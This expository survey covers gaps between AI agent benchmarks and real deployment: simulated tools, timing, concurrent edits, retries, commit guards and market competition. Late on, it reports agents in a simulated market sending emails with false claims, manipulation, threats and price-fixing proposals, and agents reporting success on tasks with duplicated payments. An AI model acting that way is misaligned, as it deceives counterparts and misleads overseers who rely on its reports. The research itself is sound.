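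The grader required an exact match and rejected even a Chinese word with the right meaning, so the figures may overstate the harm in a real shop. Even rewording the English requests raised the error rate substantially. The right language also depends on the tool. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) uses the opposite convention and checks that field values are in the user's language, which would suit a Chinese shop with Chinese product names. Still, simulated customers who write only in English would not reveal this problem to a shop with English-only software and Chinese customers.

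Tool descriptions may also be in several languages. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents succeeded on 68% of tasks when all the descriptions were in English and 55% when the descriptions mixed five languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language.

Newer models still make language errors. *BabelArena* (2026) classified 1,600 failed runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil by agents that included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. Tamil had the largest share of failures in which the agent used the wrong language, mainly in tool calls. These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often the newer models fail.

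### Tools and records played by a language model

τ-bench's tools are ordinary programs, so they update the records correctly every time. Writing such programs for hundreds of different businesses is expensive. Some developers instead have a language model play the tools as well: it reads the agent's tool call and makes up both the reply and the change to the records. Yao and colleagues mention an early example, ToolEmu, which uses simulated tools to look for safety risks. Others use the method to produce practice environments for training agents.

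In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately seven models do this, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected 400 tool calls from 167 simulated businesses and services, and ran the real program for each call to get the correct result. Each model received the call, the tool's code and the records as they stood before the call, and had to predict the reply and list every change to the records.

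| Changes the call should make | Records correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 99% to 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 22% to 50% |
| 3 to 6 | 8.5% to 17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 4% to 28% |

The models were nearly perfect on calls that didn't have to change anything, but across all calls that did, even the best model got the records right only 23% of the time. Some models did slightly better on the longest lists of changes than on medium ones, because many long lists repeat the same change across entries.

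A refund can require five changes: the order's status, the complaint's status, the customer's balance, the stock count and the time of the last update. For calls with exactly five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time. The models often left out side effects such as the stock count. They also couldn't know values that exist only when the program runs, such as the current time. A wrong timestamp counts as a failure here, although it might not matter in a test, so the rate of harmful errors is lower than the failure rate.

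On the other hand, the models had an easier job than many simulators do. They received the current records with every call, while a simulator often has to work them out from the conversation so far and can build on its own earlier mistakes. All seven ran without extended reasoning, which might have helped. A small model trained for the job had a higher share of correct records over all 400 calls (45.3%, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven), but it too was almost always wrong on calls with five or more changes.

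The reply often looked right even when the records were wrong. When a call with three or more changes left the records wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. In the refund example, the agent would read that the refund had gone through, but the complaint would still be open in the records.

Liu, Hui and colleagues did not measure how such errors affect agents' scores. The direction probably depends on the grader. If the grader compares the final records with the correct ones, as τ-bench's does, a lost change makes a correct agent fail, which makes the score too low. If the grader checks only the conversation and the tools' replies, it won't detect the lost change, and missing side effects could then make the test too easy. For example, if selling a kettle never reduces the stock, the shop never runs out, and the agent never has to tell a customer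 that the replacement is unavailable.

A simulated tool would be too helpful in a more direct way if it accepted calls that the real one would refuse, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist. In the 20 cases in *EnvSimBench* where the real program returned an error, all seven models correctly left the records unchanged. But they could read the program's code, including the conditions under which it refuses a call. A simulator that has only a short description of each tool has to guess those conditions, and the experiment did not test how often it would accept calls that the real tool would refuse.

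## Tests in which the world waits for the agent

A simulated shop with realistic customers and accurate records can still leave out the passage of time. Researchers call an environment synchronous if, like the refund harness, it stays the same while the agent reasons. An asynchronous environment can change even when the agent does nothing. Language models tend to make better decisions when they reason for longer, and a synchronous test measures this benefit but not any harm from the delay.

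### What happens to a late action

Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the state of the environment at time *t*, π(*s<sub>t</sub>*) the action the agent chooses for that state, and *f* the rule that produces the next state. In a synchronous test,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

Now suppose the world keeps moving and the agent needs *d* time steps to decide. The environment first goes through *d* steps with no action, written ∅, and the agent's choice then takes effect in a later state:

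$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k, \varnothing)\ \text{ for } k = t, \dots, t+d-1, \qquad s_{t+d+1} = f(s_{t+d}, \pi(s_t))$$

The agent chose its action for *s<sub>t</sub>*, but the action takes effect in *s<sub>t+d</sub>*. If nothing relevant changed in between, the delay does no harm. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmful case the stale state problem.

Suppose an airline holds a seat for 30 seconds. A fast agent takes 20 seconds to compare the options and picks the right seat 80% of the time. A slow agent takes 40 seconds and picks the right seat 95% of the time. A synchronous test gives them 80% and 95%. With the real airline, the fast agent still gets 80%, but the slow one gets 0% because every hold expires before it chooses.

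Most opportunities don't have such a sharp deadline. If other customers take seats at random, and a seat stays free for *m* seconds on average, an agent with accuracy *p* that needs *d* seconds succeeds with probability

$$p\,e^{-d/m}$$

If seats last one minute on average, the fast agent succeeds 57% of the time and the slow one 49%. If they last ten minutes, the fast agent succeeds 77% of the time and the slow one 89%. The slow agent does better only if seats last about two minutes or more on average. The result also depends on the hardware, since the slow agent would do better however long seats last if its provider ran the model twice as fast.

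### Timed tasks on a simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which an agent operates a simulated smartphone with apps for email, chat, calendars, shopping and cabs. Events in each scenario, such as an incoming message, are scheduled for a set time or a set delay after another event. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so events can happen before the agent finishes reasoning. The agent learns of new messages through notifications at the start of its next step.

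The Time category has 160 scenarios, each lasting up to five minutes. In one, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The grader compares every action that changes something, such as a message or an order, with a list that people prepared in advance. A timed action can come at most 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. The agent therefore has to order the cab between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after sending the messages, or it fails the whole scenario.

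The table shows success rates for three models. GPT-5 appears twice because it has settings for how long it reasons.

| Category | GPT-5 (high) | GPT-5 (minimal) | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution (making many changes in order) | 69.2% | 31.9% | 57.9% | 39.2% |
| Search (gathering facts) | 79.6% | 26.2% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| Ambiguity (noticing unclear requests) | 51.9% | 20.6% | 24.2% | 18.1% |
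| Adaptability (revising a plan after new events) | 40.4% | 19.2% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Time (acting at the right moment) | 0.0% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Noise (coping with tool failures and distractions) | 35.4% | 13.1% | 27.7% | 20.4% |
| Agent2Agent (working through other agents) | 17.9% | 11.5% | 27.9% | 20.4% |
| Average | 42.1% | 18.2% | 34.8% | 25.8% |

GPT-5 on its high setting had the best average score of the models tested, but it failed every Time scenario in all three runs. Longer reasoning more than doubled GPT-5's score on Execution and reduced its score on Time from 5.2% to zero.

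To check that slowness was the cause, Froger and colleagues ran the Time scenarios again without counting the time the model took to generate text. GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. A company choosing an agent for timed tasks from the second run would have picked GPT-5, even though it was the worst choice when generation time counted.

Slowness explains only part of the failures, since GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the scenarios when its reasoning took no simulated time. Longer reasoning also doesn't always make an agent late. The version of Claude 4 Sonnet that reasons before each step scored 8.5% on Time, slightly above the ordinary version, and generally needed fewer steps to finish a task.

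These models date from 2025, and in June 2026 the latest entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* were still from September 2025. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 combinations of newer models and agent software, such as Claude Code and Codex, on the 800 main scenarios. The highest Time score was 34.4%, far above the 2025 scores. The best average across categories was 62.8%, but every combination still scored low on Time and Adaptability. *SCLATE* notes that the scores partly reflect how quickly each provider's servers responded.

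### Measuring time in tokens

Asynchronous tests are hard to repeat because server speed varies, so the same agent may miss a deadline on a busy afternoon and meet it at night. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring time in tokens, the word fragments a language model generates one at a time. Its Real-Time Reasoning Gym consists of three games: crossing lanes of traffic, steering a snake towards apples that soon disappear, and cooking with a partner who follows a script. A game advances one step each time the agent generates a set number of tokens. If the agent has not chosen a move by then, its character keeps going in the same direction or stands still.

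Wen and colleagues compared three designs built on DeepSeek models. The planning agent reasons for as long as it needs and then produces a series of moves. The reactive agent makes a quick decision at every step. A third design, AgileThinker, runs both kinds of reasoning in parallel, and its fast model reads the slow model's unfinished reasoning before choosing each move. The table gives their average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale where 1 is the highest reward seen in any run:

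| Tokens per game step | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent was the best of the three when the game was slow and the worst when it was fast. In one snake game, it followed a plan made for a position the snake had already left, and hit a wall.

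Deciding quickly is not enough when the game is hard. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, often because it went for the nearest apple and trapped itself. AgileThinker's score fell less, from 0.88 to 0.50.

The time pressure was mild by everyday standards. On DeepSeek's own service, each token took about 0.047 seconds, so even 4,000 tokens gave the agent about three minutes per move. A service ten times faster would cut this to about 19 seconds, still far too slow for real traffic. Wen and colleagues also ran the games against a real clock, with six minutes per step. The three designs finished in the same order as in the token-based test at that speed. They warn against using the token clock to compare models from different developers, because models divide text into tokens differently.

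### Training and running agents while the world moves

Schneider and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to play a road-crossing game and a snake game under much tighter limits of 50 to 400 tokens per step. They combined three changes to ordinary training: the game kept moving while the model reasoned, the model received each new state in the middle of its reasoning, and the game started slowly and sped up over the course of training. They compared the result with a model trained in a game that waited, and with one that had to choose a move within a fixed number of tokens. The table shows how often each model won a road-crossing task that it had not practised:

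| Training method | 400 tokens per step | 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 49% | 8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 97% | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| All three changes | 95% | 92% | 88% | 69% |

The model trained in the waiting game lost only when cars hit it while it was still reasoning, so it would presumably have won nearly every game in a synchronous test. The model with the fixed limit always moved in time, but made fatal mistakes because it couldn't reason for long enough. Training with all three changes reduced both kinds of failure, but at the fastest speed the resulting model still lost 19% of games by acting too late and 12% through bad moves.

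Most of the improvement came from letting the game move during training. On the snake tasks used in training, at 50 tokens per step, this raised the average reward from 0.02 to 0.55. Showing new states during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and speeding the game up gradually raised it to 0.85. On an unfamiliar snake task, all three together reached only 0.60. Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in simple games. They point out that nobody can slow down the physical world for training. Developers would have to do the gradual speed-up in a simulator.

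Agents can also handle new information while they reason without any extra training. For *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) built software that runs several copies of a model at once and lets them read each other's working memory. One copy can keep reasoning while another reads new input. The team tested it on 34 tasks in which the agent watches a stream of computer logs for faults such as memory leaks:

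| Agent, using the same Qwen model | Correct answers | Share of log events seen before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log, then answers | 21 of 34 | 100% |
| Reads and reasons in turn, may answer early | 16 of 34 | 59% |
| Reads and reasons at the same time | 19 of 34 | 55% |

With so few tasks, differences of two or three correct answers could easily be chance. The agents also needed an instruction to ignore unrelated problems. Without it, the model fell so far behind the logs that its accuracy dropped below 10%. Yakushev and colleagues warn of a new risk when an agent reasons and acts at the same time, because it may take a harmful action before a slower check can stop it.

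Even an agent that keeps up may handle new information badly. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents that hand parts of a task to helpers and keep working while they wait for the results. The agents completed an average of 29.7% of tasks when all the results arrived together and 26.0% when they arrived one at a time during the work, and all nine did worse in the second case. The harness released results mainly according to the agent's progress, so slow reasoning is unlikely to explain the drop. In a comparison of selected runs, some agents finished before they had used all the results they needed, and others acted on assumptions before checking the evidence. The average loss was under 4 percentage points, which is small compared with the effect of deadlines in Gaia2.

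### When waiting makes no difference

Schneider and colleagues consider synchronous environments suitable for programming and most computer use, where little changes until the agent acts. If an agent is fixing a bug in its own copy of a program, ten extra minutes of reasoning cost money and keep the developer waiting, but the fix works just as well. In the seat example, if a seat stays free for a day on average, a 40-second delay lowers the slow agent's success rate by only about 0.04 percentage points, so a synchronous test can rank agents by accuracy alone.

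The same skill can require a different test in another job. When an agent fixes the same bug while a shop's website is down, speed matters, and a faster but slightly less accurate agent may save the shop more money. If colleagues are also editing the program, the agent may find that its copy is out of date by the time it finishes. In customer service, the refund rules won't change within a minute, but a real customer may give up if every reply takes 40 seconds, whereas the simulated customer in τ-bench waits indefinitely.

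By contrast, *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark based on fast multiplayer shooting games, runs the game and each agent as separate processes, so the game and the other agents continue while one agent reasons.

A simulated world that changes only when the agent acts can also make a test too hard. Suppose a payment service fails and recovers two minutes later. A deployed agent could wait and try again, but waiting doesn't help in a synchronous test where the service recovers only if the agent does something else.

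## Shared records, simultaneous changes and commitments

When other agents or people can edit the same records, an agent can fail even if it works quickly and makes no mistakes. A standard harness can't show these failures, because it either runs agents one after another or gives each one a private copy of the records. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that even tests with several agents usually report a single success rate. A developer can't tell from that number whether the agents lacked skill or got in each other's way.

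### A repair and a copy at the same time

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such a failure on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs many programs as separate services. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image, the packaged copy of a program that the cluster uses to start it. Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the correct image. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of the three, called geo. A canary is a second version of a service that receives a small share of the traffic, so that engineers can try a release on a few customers first. B's instructions were to read geo's current image and build the canary from it.

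| Time | Event | Geo's image | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update takes effect | Bad | No canary yet |
| Before 4.5 s | A lists all services and finds three to repair | Bad | No canary yet |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | Bad | No canary yet |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary from the image it read | Bad | Bad |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list | Good | Bad |

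Both agents reported success, but the canary kept the bad image. No alarm went off because the canary wasn't running yet and wouldn't receive customer traffic until the next release.

The agents could have run one after the other, in either order, without trouble. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished before A started, A would have found four bad images instead of three and repaired them all. A harness that runs the agents sequentially would therefore pass both.

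Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted no differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. That claim is slightly too strong. A's final check listed the new canary, but A decided it was outside the task. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. B had no such opportunity, because its reading was accurate at the time and it received no notice of the later repair.

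Giving each agent its own things to change would not have prevented the failure either. A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, so their changes never overlapped. The failure came from a stale read, in which an agent acts on a value that has since changed. Yang and colleagues describe a second common failure, the lost update, in which two agents edit separate copies of the same version of a file and whichever saves last erases the other's work. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, working from a bug report that was still open.

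### Serialisability

Database engineers judge simultaneous work by a standard called serialisability. A run is serialisable if it matches at least one run in which the same agents work one after another, in whatever order. Each agent must read the same data in both runs, and the final records must be the same.

One way to test whether a run is serialisable is to draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first must come before the second. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A. But A listed the services before B added the canary, so A must come before B. The two arrows form a loop, so no serial order satisfies both. A run is serialisable if its arrows contain no loop.

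A serial run meets the standard automatically. However many serial runs a developer makes, none of them can reveal a violation.

### How quickly conflicts become likely

Suppose any two agents working at the same time have a 1% chance of a conflict. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so if the pairs are independent,

$$P(\text{at least one conflict}) = 1 - 0.99^{\,n(n-1)/2}$$

| Agents at work | Pairs | Chance of at least one conflict |
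|---|---|---|
| 1 (serial run) | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% |

Testing a single pair of agents doesn't help much, because a developer who runs them together 20 times still has an 82% chance of seeing no conflict.

Conflicts lower the score by much less than 85%. Suppose each conflict ruins the task of one of the two agents, chosen at random. Each agent then has a 0.5% chance of losing its task to a conflict with any given one of the other 19 agents, or about 9% in total. An agent that passes 90% of its tasks in serial runs would pass about 82% in a group of 20.

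Real conflicts cluster around popular records, so they are not independent. Clustering makes a group less likely to have any conflict, but the average stays at 1.9 conflicts per group of 20. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an extreme case at Cursor, a coding tool company, where a large group of agents was rebuilding the database program SQLite from its manual. The agents ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashing edits to the same code) before the team paused the run at around two hours. One file accounted for 7,771 of them, and 1,173 different agents had worked on it. When agents met a conflict, they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

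Cursor then redesigned the system. Among other changes, it stopped different planning agents from deciding the same question, split up oversized files, and had a neutral agent resolve conflicts. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. The conflict rate evidently depends heavily on how the work is organised, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on another system will apply to their own.

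### Why the usual remedies are expensive for agents

Databases have two standard ways to keep simultaneous work serialisable. With locking, an agent reserves each record before using it. Several agents can hold a read lock on the same record, but a write lock excludes all other agents. In strict two-phase locking, the version Lyu and colleagues tested, an agent keeps all its locks until it finishes. With optimistic control, agents don't wait for one another. Each agent prepares its changes privately, and at the end the software checks whether any record the agent read has since changed. If so, the software discards the work and the agent starts again.

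Locking and optimistic control both suit database operations that take milliseconds. An agent may reason for minutes between reading a record and changing it, and under locking everyone else who needs that record has to wait. Under optimistic control, one conflict can waste all of that reasoning. Agents also read far more than they need, such as every file in a project, so they lock more records and more often find that something they read has changed.

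In the canary case, locking and optimistic control both produced a correct canary, but they took longer than running the agents one after the other (50.2 seconds). Running the agents together without coordination took 31.8 seconds but gave the wrong result. With locking, each agent soon held a read lock that blocked the other's write. The software broke this deadlock by cancelling B's work, and the run took 53.1 seconds. With optimistic control, B lost about 32 seconds of work and the run took 63.7 seconds.

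Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten workloads, running each ten times. They took five tasks from an office-work benchmark and five from a benchmark of cluster repairs. Tasks in those benchmarks never compete for the same object, so for each one the team wrote a second agent's task that was sure to interfere with it. Uncoordinated agents produced a result consistent with some serial order in only 13% of trials. They would do much better on ordinary pairs of tasks, because every pair here was built to conflict.

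| Method | Speed relative to working in turn | Token cost relative to working in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same |
| Locking | 1.04 times | Substantially higher |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Locking and optimistic control both raised correctness sharply but removed nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts.

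CoAgent, the team's method, fixes the order of the agents in advance. When an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the software notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. In the canary case, B received the notice and replaced the canary's image with a single command, and the run took 32.8 seconds. Across all ten workloads, correctness was about 5 points lower than in serial runs, because in five of the 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a notice was relevant. Every trial involved two agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with 20 agents.

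Khan measured smaller overheads. Locking multiplied token use by at most 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a form of optimistic control added about 8% on one workload. Khan also shows that such results depend heavily on the tasks. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote something based on outdated data was 1%, 35% or 100%, depending on the workload, though Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to give extreme results.

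Optimistic control can also work well when software can easily check the combined result. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a system in which several coding agents each work on a separate copy of a program and tests check the code when the copies are merged. It solved 63.3% of its tasks, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for several agents sharing one workspace. A serial test would underestimate how well agents perform with separate copies and overestimate how well they perform in a shared workspace.

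Cursor met the same problems in practice, as Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Twenty agents that coordinated through a shared file with locks did only as much work as two or three would have. Some held locks for too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without taking a lock. Cursor adds that agents rarely used a tool that let them wait for another agent's work. Optimistic control was more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy among the agents, which no method of protecting records would fix.

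### What must hold when a change takes effect

A commit is the moment a change takes effect for everyone. Commits in the refund harness always go smoothly, but in a real shop they can go wrong in several ways.

Suppose the agent reads that a complaint is open, reasons for 40 seconds and issues a refund. If a clerk settles the complaint during those 40 seconds, the customer is paid twice, unless the software checks the complaint's status in the same step that issues the refund. Checking even one second earlier leaves time for the clerk to act.

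In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) created this problem in τ-bench's simulated shop by letting several agents work on the same order at once. Some tried to cancel it and others tried to change its address. Runs with four agents averaged three conflicting changes and runs with eight averaged seven, which means every change after the first relied on outdated information. Locking the order during each tool call made no difference, because the agents released the lock between reading and writing. The conflicts disappeared when the software rejected any write based on an outdated reading. The researchers forced the overlap, so these figures don't show how often two agents would pick the same order by chance.

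A check on an agent's work depends on an accurate record of what the agent relied on. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of four programming agents that share a description of a database. One switches the description to a different kind of database, and two others keep writing code for the old one. The S-Bus system logs which version of each document an agent has fetched, and rejects the agent's work if any of those documents has since changed. In a test on planning data systems, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated view without this check, compared with none of 638 with it.

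The zero applies only to material the log captured. On Khan's main workload, the log for a single step captured about 26% of the material the agents used. Keeping the log for a whole session raised the coverage, but Khan puts the true figure below 70%. The check also does not make the agents' work consistent. When several agents wrote into one shared text, a language model judging the results found contradictions in all of the texts written with the check and in 85.6% of those written without it. The check had preserved every agent's contribution, including the ones that contradicted each other.

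#### Repeating a change after a timeout

An agent whose refund request times out may pay the customer twice if it tries again, or not at all if it gives up. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on tasks involving six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The instructions told the agents to make sure that every action happened exactly once. The strongest models duplicated an action at very different rates depending on the fault:

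| Fault in the test | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The change went through but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress when the agent checked | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models handled lost confirmations well because they checked the records before retrying. Weaker models checked less reliably and produced duplicates in 18% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, checking didn't help because the records did not yet show the change. In the third case, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to suspect a problem. All these rates apply only when the fault occurs.

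Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the second problem. The proof compares two situations that both begin with a timeout. In the first, the request is lost for good, so an agent that completes the task has to send it again, say within *T* seconds. In the second, the request takes effect after δ seconds. Until then the agent sees the same thing as in the first, so it sends the request again here too. If δ is longer than *T* (plus any delay before the records show a change), the customer receives two refunds. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

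The standard solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it tries again. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li let every service accept keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the second.

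*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period in which it happens. If the software recomputed the key for each attempt, a retry in the next period would get a new key and could pay the customer again. If the period were too long, the service could mistake a second, genuine refund of the same amount for a repeat.

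Some models also choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an irrelevant one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the irrelevant key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

In Li's experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so a grader that relies on the agent's report would miss nearly all of these errors. Comparing only the final records would miss cases where the agent charged a customer twice and then refunded them, which Li counts as duplicates because the second charge did happen.

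#### Changes that span several systems or cannot be undone

Some tasks require two systems to change together. For example, sending a replacement kettle instead of a refund requires the stock system to release a kettle and the payment system to cancel the refund. In two-phase commit, a coordinating program has each system prepare its change and confirm that the change can be completed. If every system confirms, the coordinator instructs them all to go ahead. Otherwise, it instructs them all to drop the change.

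Every system has to support the preparation step. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and email servers don't, and that software outside those systems can't add it. If the stock system releases the kettle and the payment system then keeps failing, the transaction is left half finished.

The agent can then take a compensating action, such as returning the kettle to stock. This restores the records but does not always undo the other effects of the original action. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a customer who was charged by mistake may have missed a rent payment before the money came back. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. The agent can send a correction, but the customer has already read the first email.

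Mohammadi and colleagues compared ways of preventing mistaken emails in 500 trials where the task failed or was called off. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of the 500 emails. Systems that held each email until the rest of the task was final sent none, and they still delivered all the emails in 500 trials where the task succeeded. Holding emails this way depends on someone labelling the email tool as irreversible. When they mislabelled it, their own system sent 300.

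#### What mock tools leave out

A harness built like τ-bench's skips all of these difficulties:

| Requirement in a real shop | Why the agent can pass the test without it |
|---|---|
| A check at the moment of writing | Nobody else can change the record after the agent reads it |
| Protection against repeated changes | Every call gets an answer, so the agent never has to guess |
| Two-phase commit | All the records are in one copied database |
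| Compensating or delayed actions | The harness discards the records after each run, and no real email goes out |

Several newer tests do make tools fail. Li reviewed them and found that they measure whether the agent eventually completes the task, but not whether a call that seemed to fail had taken effect. In such a test, trying again after every timeout looks like good behaviour. An agent trained or chosen for a high score could therefore be more likely to pay customers twice.

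### Three ways to guard a commit

A commit guard is a check that blocks an agent's action if the situation has changed since the agent decided on it. A guard can be too loose and let harmful actions through, or too strict and block good ones. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured both kinds of error for 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job or granting someone access. A script chose the right action for the data it had read, and a second program changed the data just before the action took effect. Some of these changes, such as a withdrawn approval, made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new note in an audit log, were harmless.

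Without a guard, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. Five of the experiment's eleven equally frequent conditions, also 45.5%, involved a harmful change, so an unguarded write went wrong every time such a change occurred. A different mix of conditions would have given a different rate, so the figure does not measure how often these changes happen in deployment.

The three guards differ in what they check. For the refund agent, an epoch guard would block the refund if anything in the shop's system had changed since the agent read the order. A version guard would block it if that order's record had changed. A predicate guard would block it only if a condition for the refund no longer held, for example because the complaint was now closed.

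| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Safe writes blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check just before writing | 45.5% | 0% |
| Epoch guard | 0% | 100% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no guard because the experimenters always made their change between the check and the write. In another experiment, programs changed the data at random moments. With 16 programs making mostly harmful changes, unguarded writes were unsafe 66% of the time. The separate check let unsafe writes through at most 0.2% of the time under any setting, because the gap between the check and the write was so short. Forcing a change into that gap shows that the gap exists, but a developer needs a test with randomly timed changes to learn how much it matters.

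The predicate guard's perfect result holds only for conditions that its author thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that those conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the guard let all five through every time. The epoch and version guards stopped three. The other two involved data in separate tables, which none of the three guards checked. In one, an agent deleted a file just as another program started to depend on it. Adding a condition about such dependencies failed when the two operations overlapped, and worked only once both programs had to lock the same record first.

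The version guard also fails if it relies on the agent to report which version it read. In a test with proposals from three small language models, Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the guard allowed an unsafe write. This happened in 4.9% of decisions across the three models, and in none when the software itself recorded which version the agent had read.

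After a guard blocks an agent, the agent's next step depends on the explanation it gets. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in cases where retrying could not be safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the message included only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. The guard would have blocked these retries too, but each one wastes time and tokens.

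### Promises between agents

Commit guards protect records that one organisation controls. Agents that work for different owners often have to rely on each other's promises instead. If one agent promises to send stock on Friday, the other may cancel its own order, and no database can reverse that decision if the stock doesn't arrive.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents kept such promises in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market. In a typical run, four agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email each other and transfer money or goods. The study covers 20 runs with 13 language models. A language model, helped by automatic checks against the simulator's records, rated 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned because they contained a false claim,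 manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices.

The emails contained 525 checkable promises to transfer money or goods. Agents kept 31.5% of the 467 promises in neutral emails (95% interval 27.4% to 35.8%) and 56.9% of the 58 promises in misaligned emails (95% interval 44.1% to 68.8%). The label applies to the whole email, so a misaligned email could contain a sincere promise alongside a false claim or an illegal proposal.

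The same pattern appeared within individual models. Only four had enough promises in both misaligned and neutral emails to compare, and all four kept more of those in misaligned emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 83% of its promises in misaligned emails and 29% in neutral ones, and GPT-5 Mini kept 69% and 33%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were able to keep their promises, so inability can't explain the false claims in misaligned emails. The study doesn't establish why the rates differ. Misaligned emails may more often have proposed a deal that the sender expected to gain from, which would have given it a reason to deliver. The rate for neutral emails may also be low partly because the team counted offers as promises, including offers that the other agent turned down.

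Agents kept about a third of their promises over both kinds of email. An agent that cancels an order whenever a competitor promises it stock would therefore run short about two times in three. In a harness where a scripted supplier always delivers, the same habit would never cause a shortage.

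## Tests without competitors

In a market, an agent can read every record correctly, act in time and still lose money because a competitor was quicker or cheaper. The agent's average result is *J*(π, ρ), where π is its policy and ρ is the set of policies its rivals follow. A test measures *J*(π, ρ<sub>test</sub>), where ρ<sub>test</sub> may represent a few scripted rivals or none, but the agent's owner receives *J*(π, ρ<sub>real</sub>). These can differ greatly even if the simulation is accurate in every other respect. Real rivals may also react to the agent, for example by cutting their prices when it takes their customers.

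### Ten agents after one bargain

Suppose an agent searches online listings for an underpriced item that the agent's owner can resell for a $100 gain. The search costs $15 in computing and fees. In a test with no rivals, the agent finds the item and nets $85.

Now suppose *n* equally fast agents look for the same item, and only the first to find it can buy it. Each wins with probability 1/*n*, so its average profit in dollars is

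$$\frac{100}{n} - 15$$

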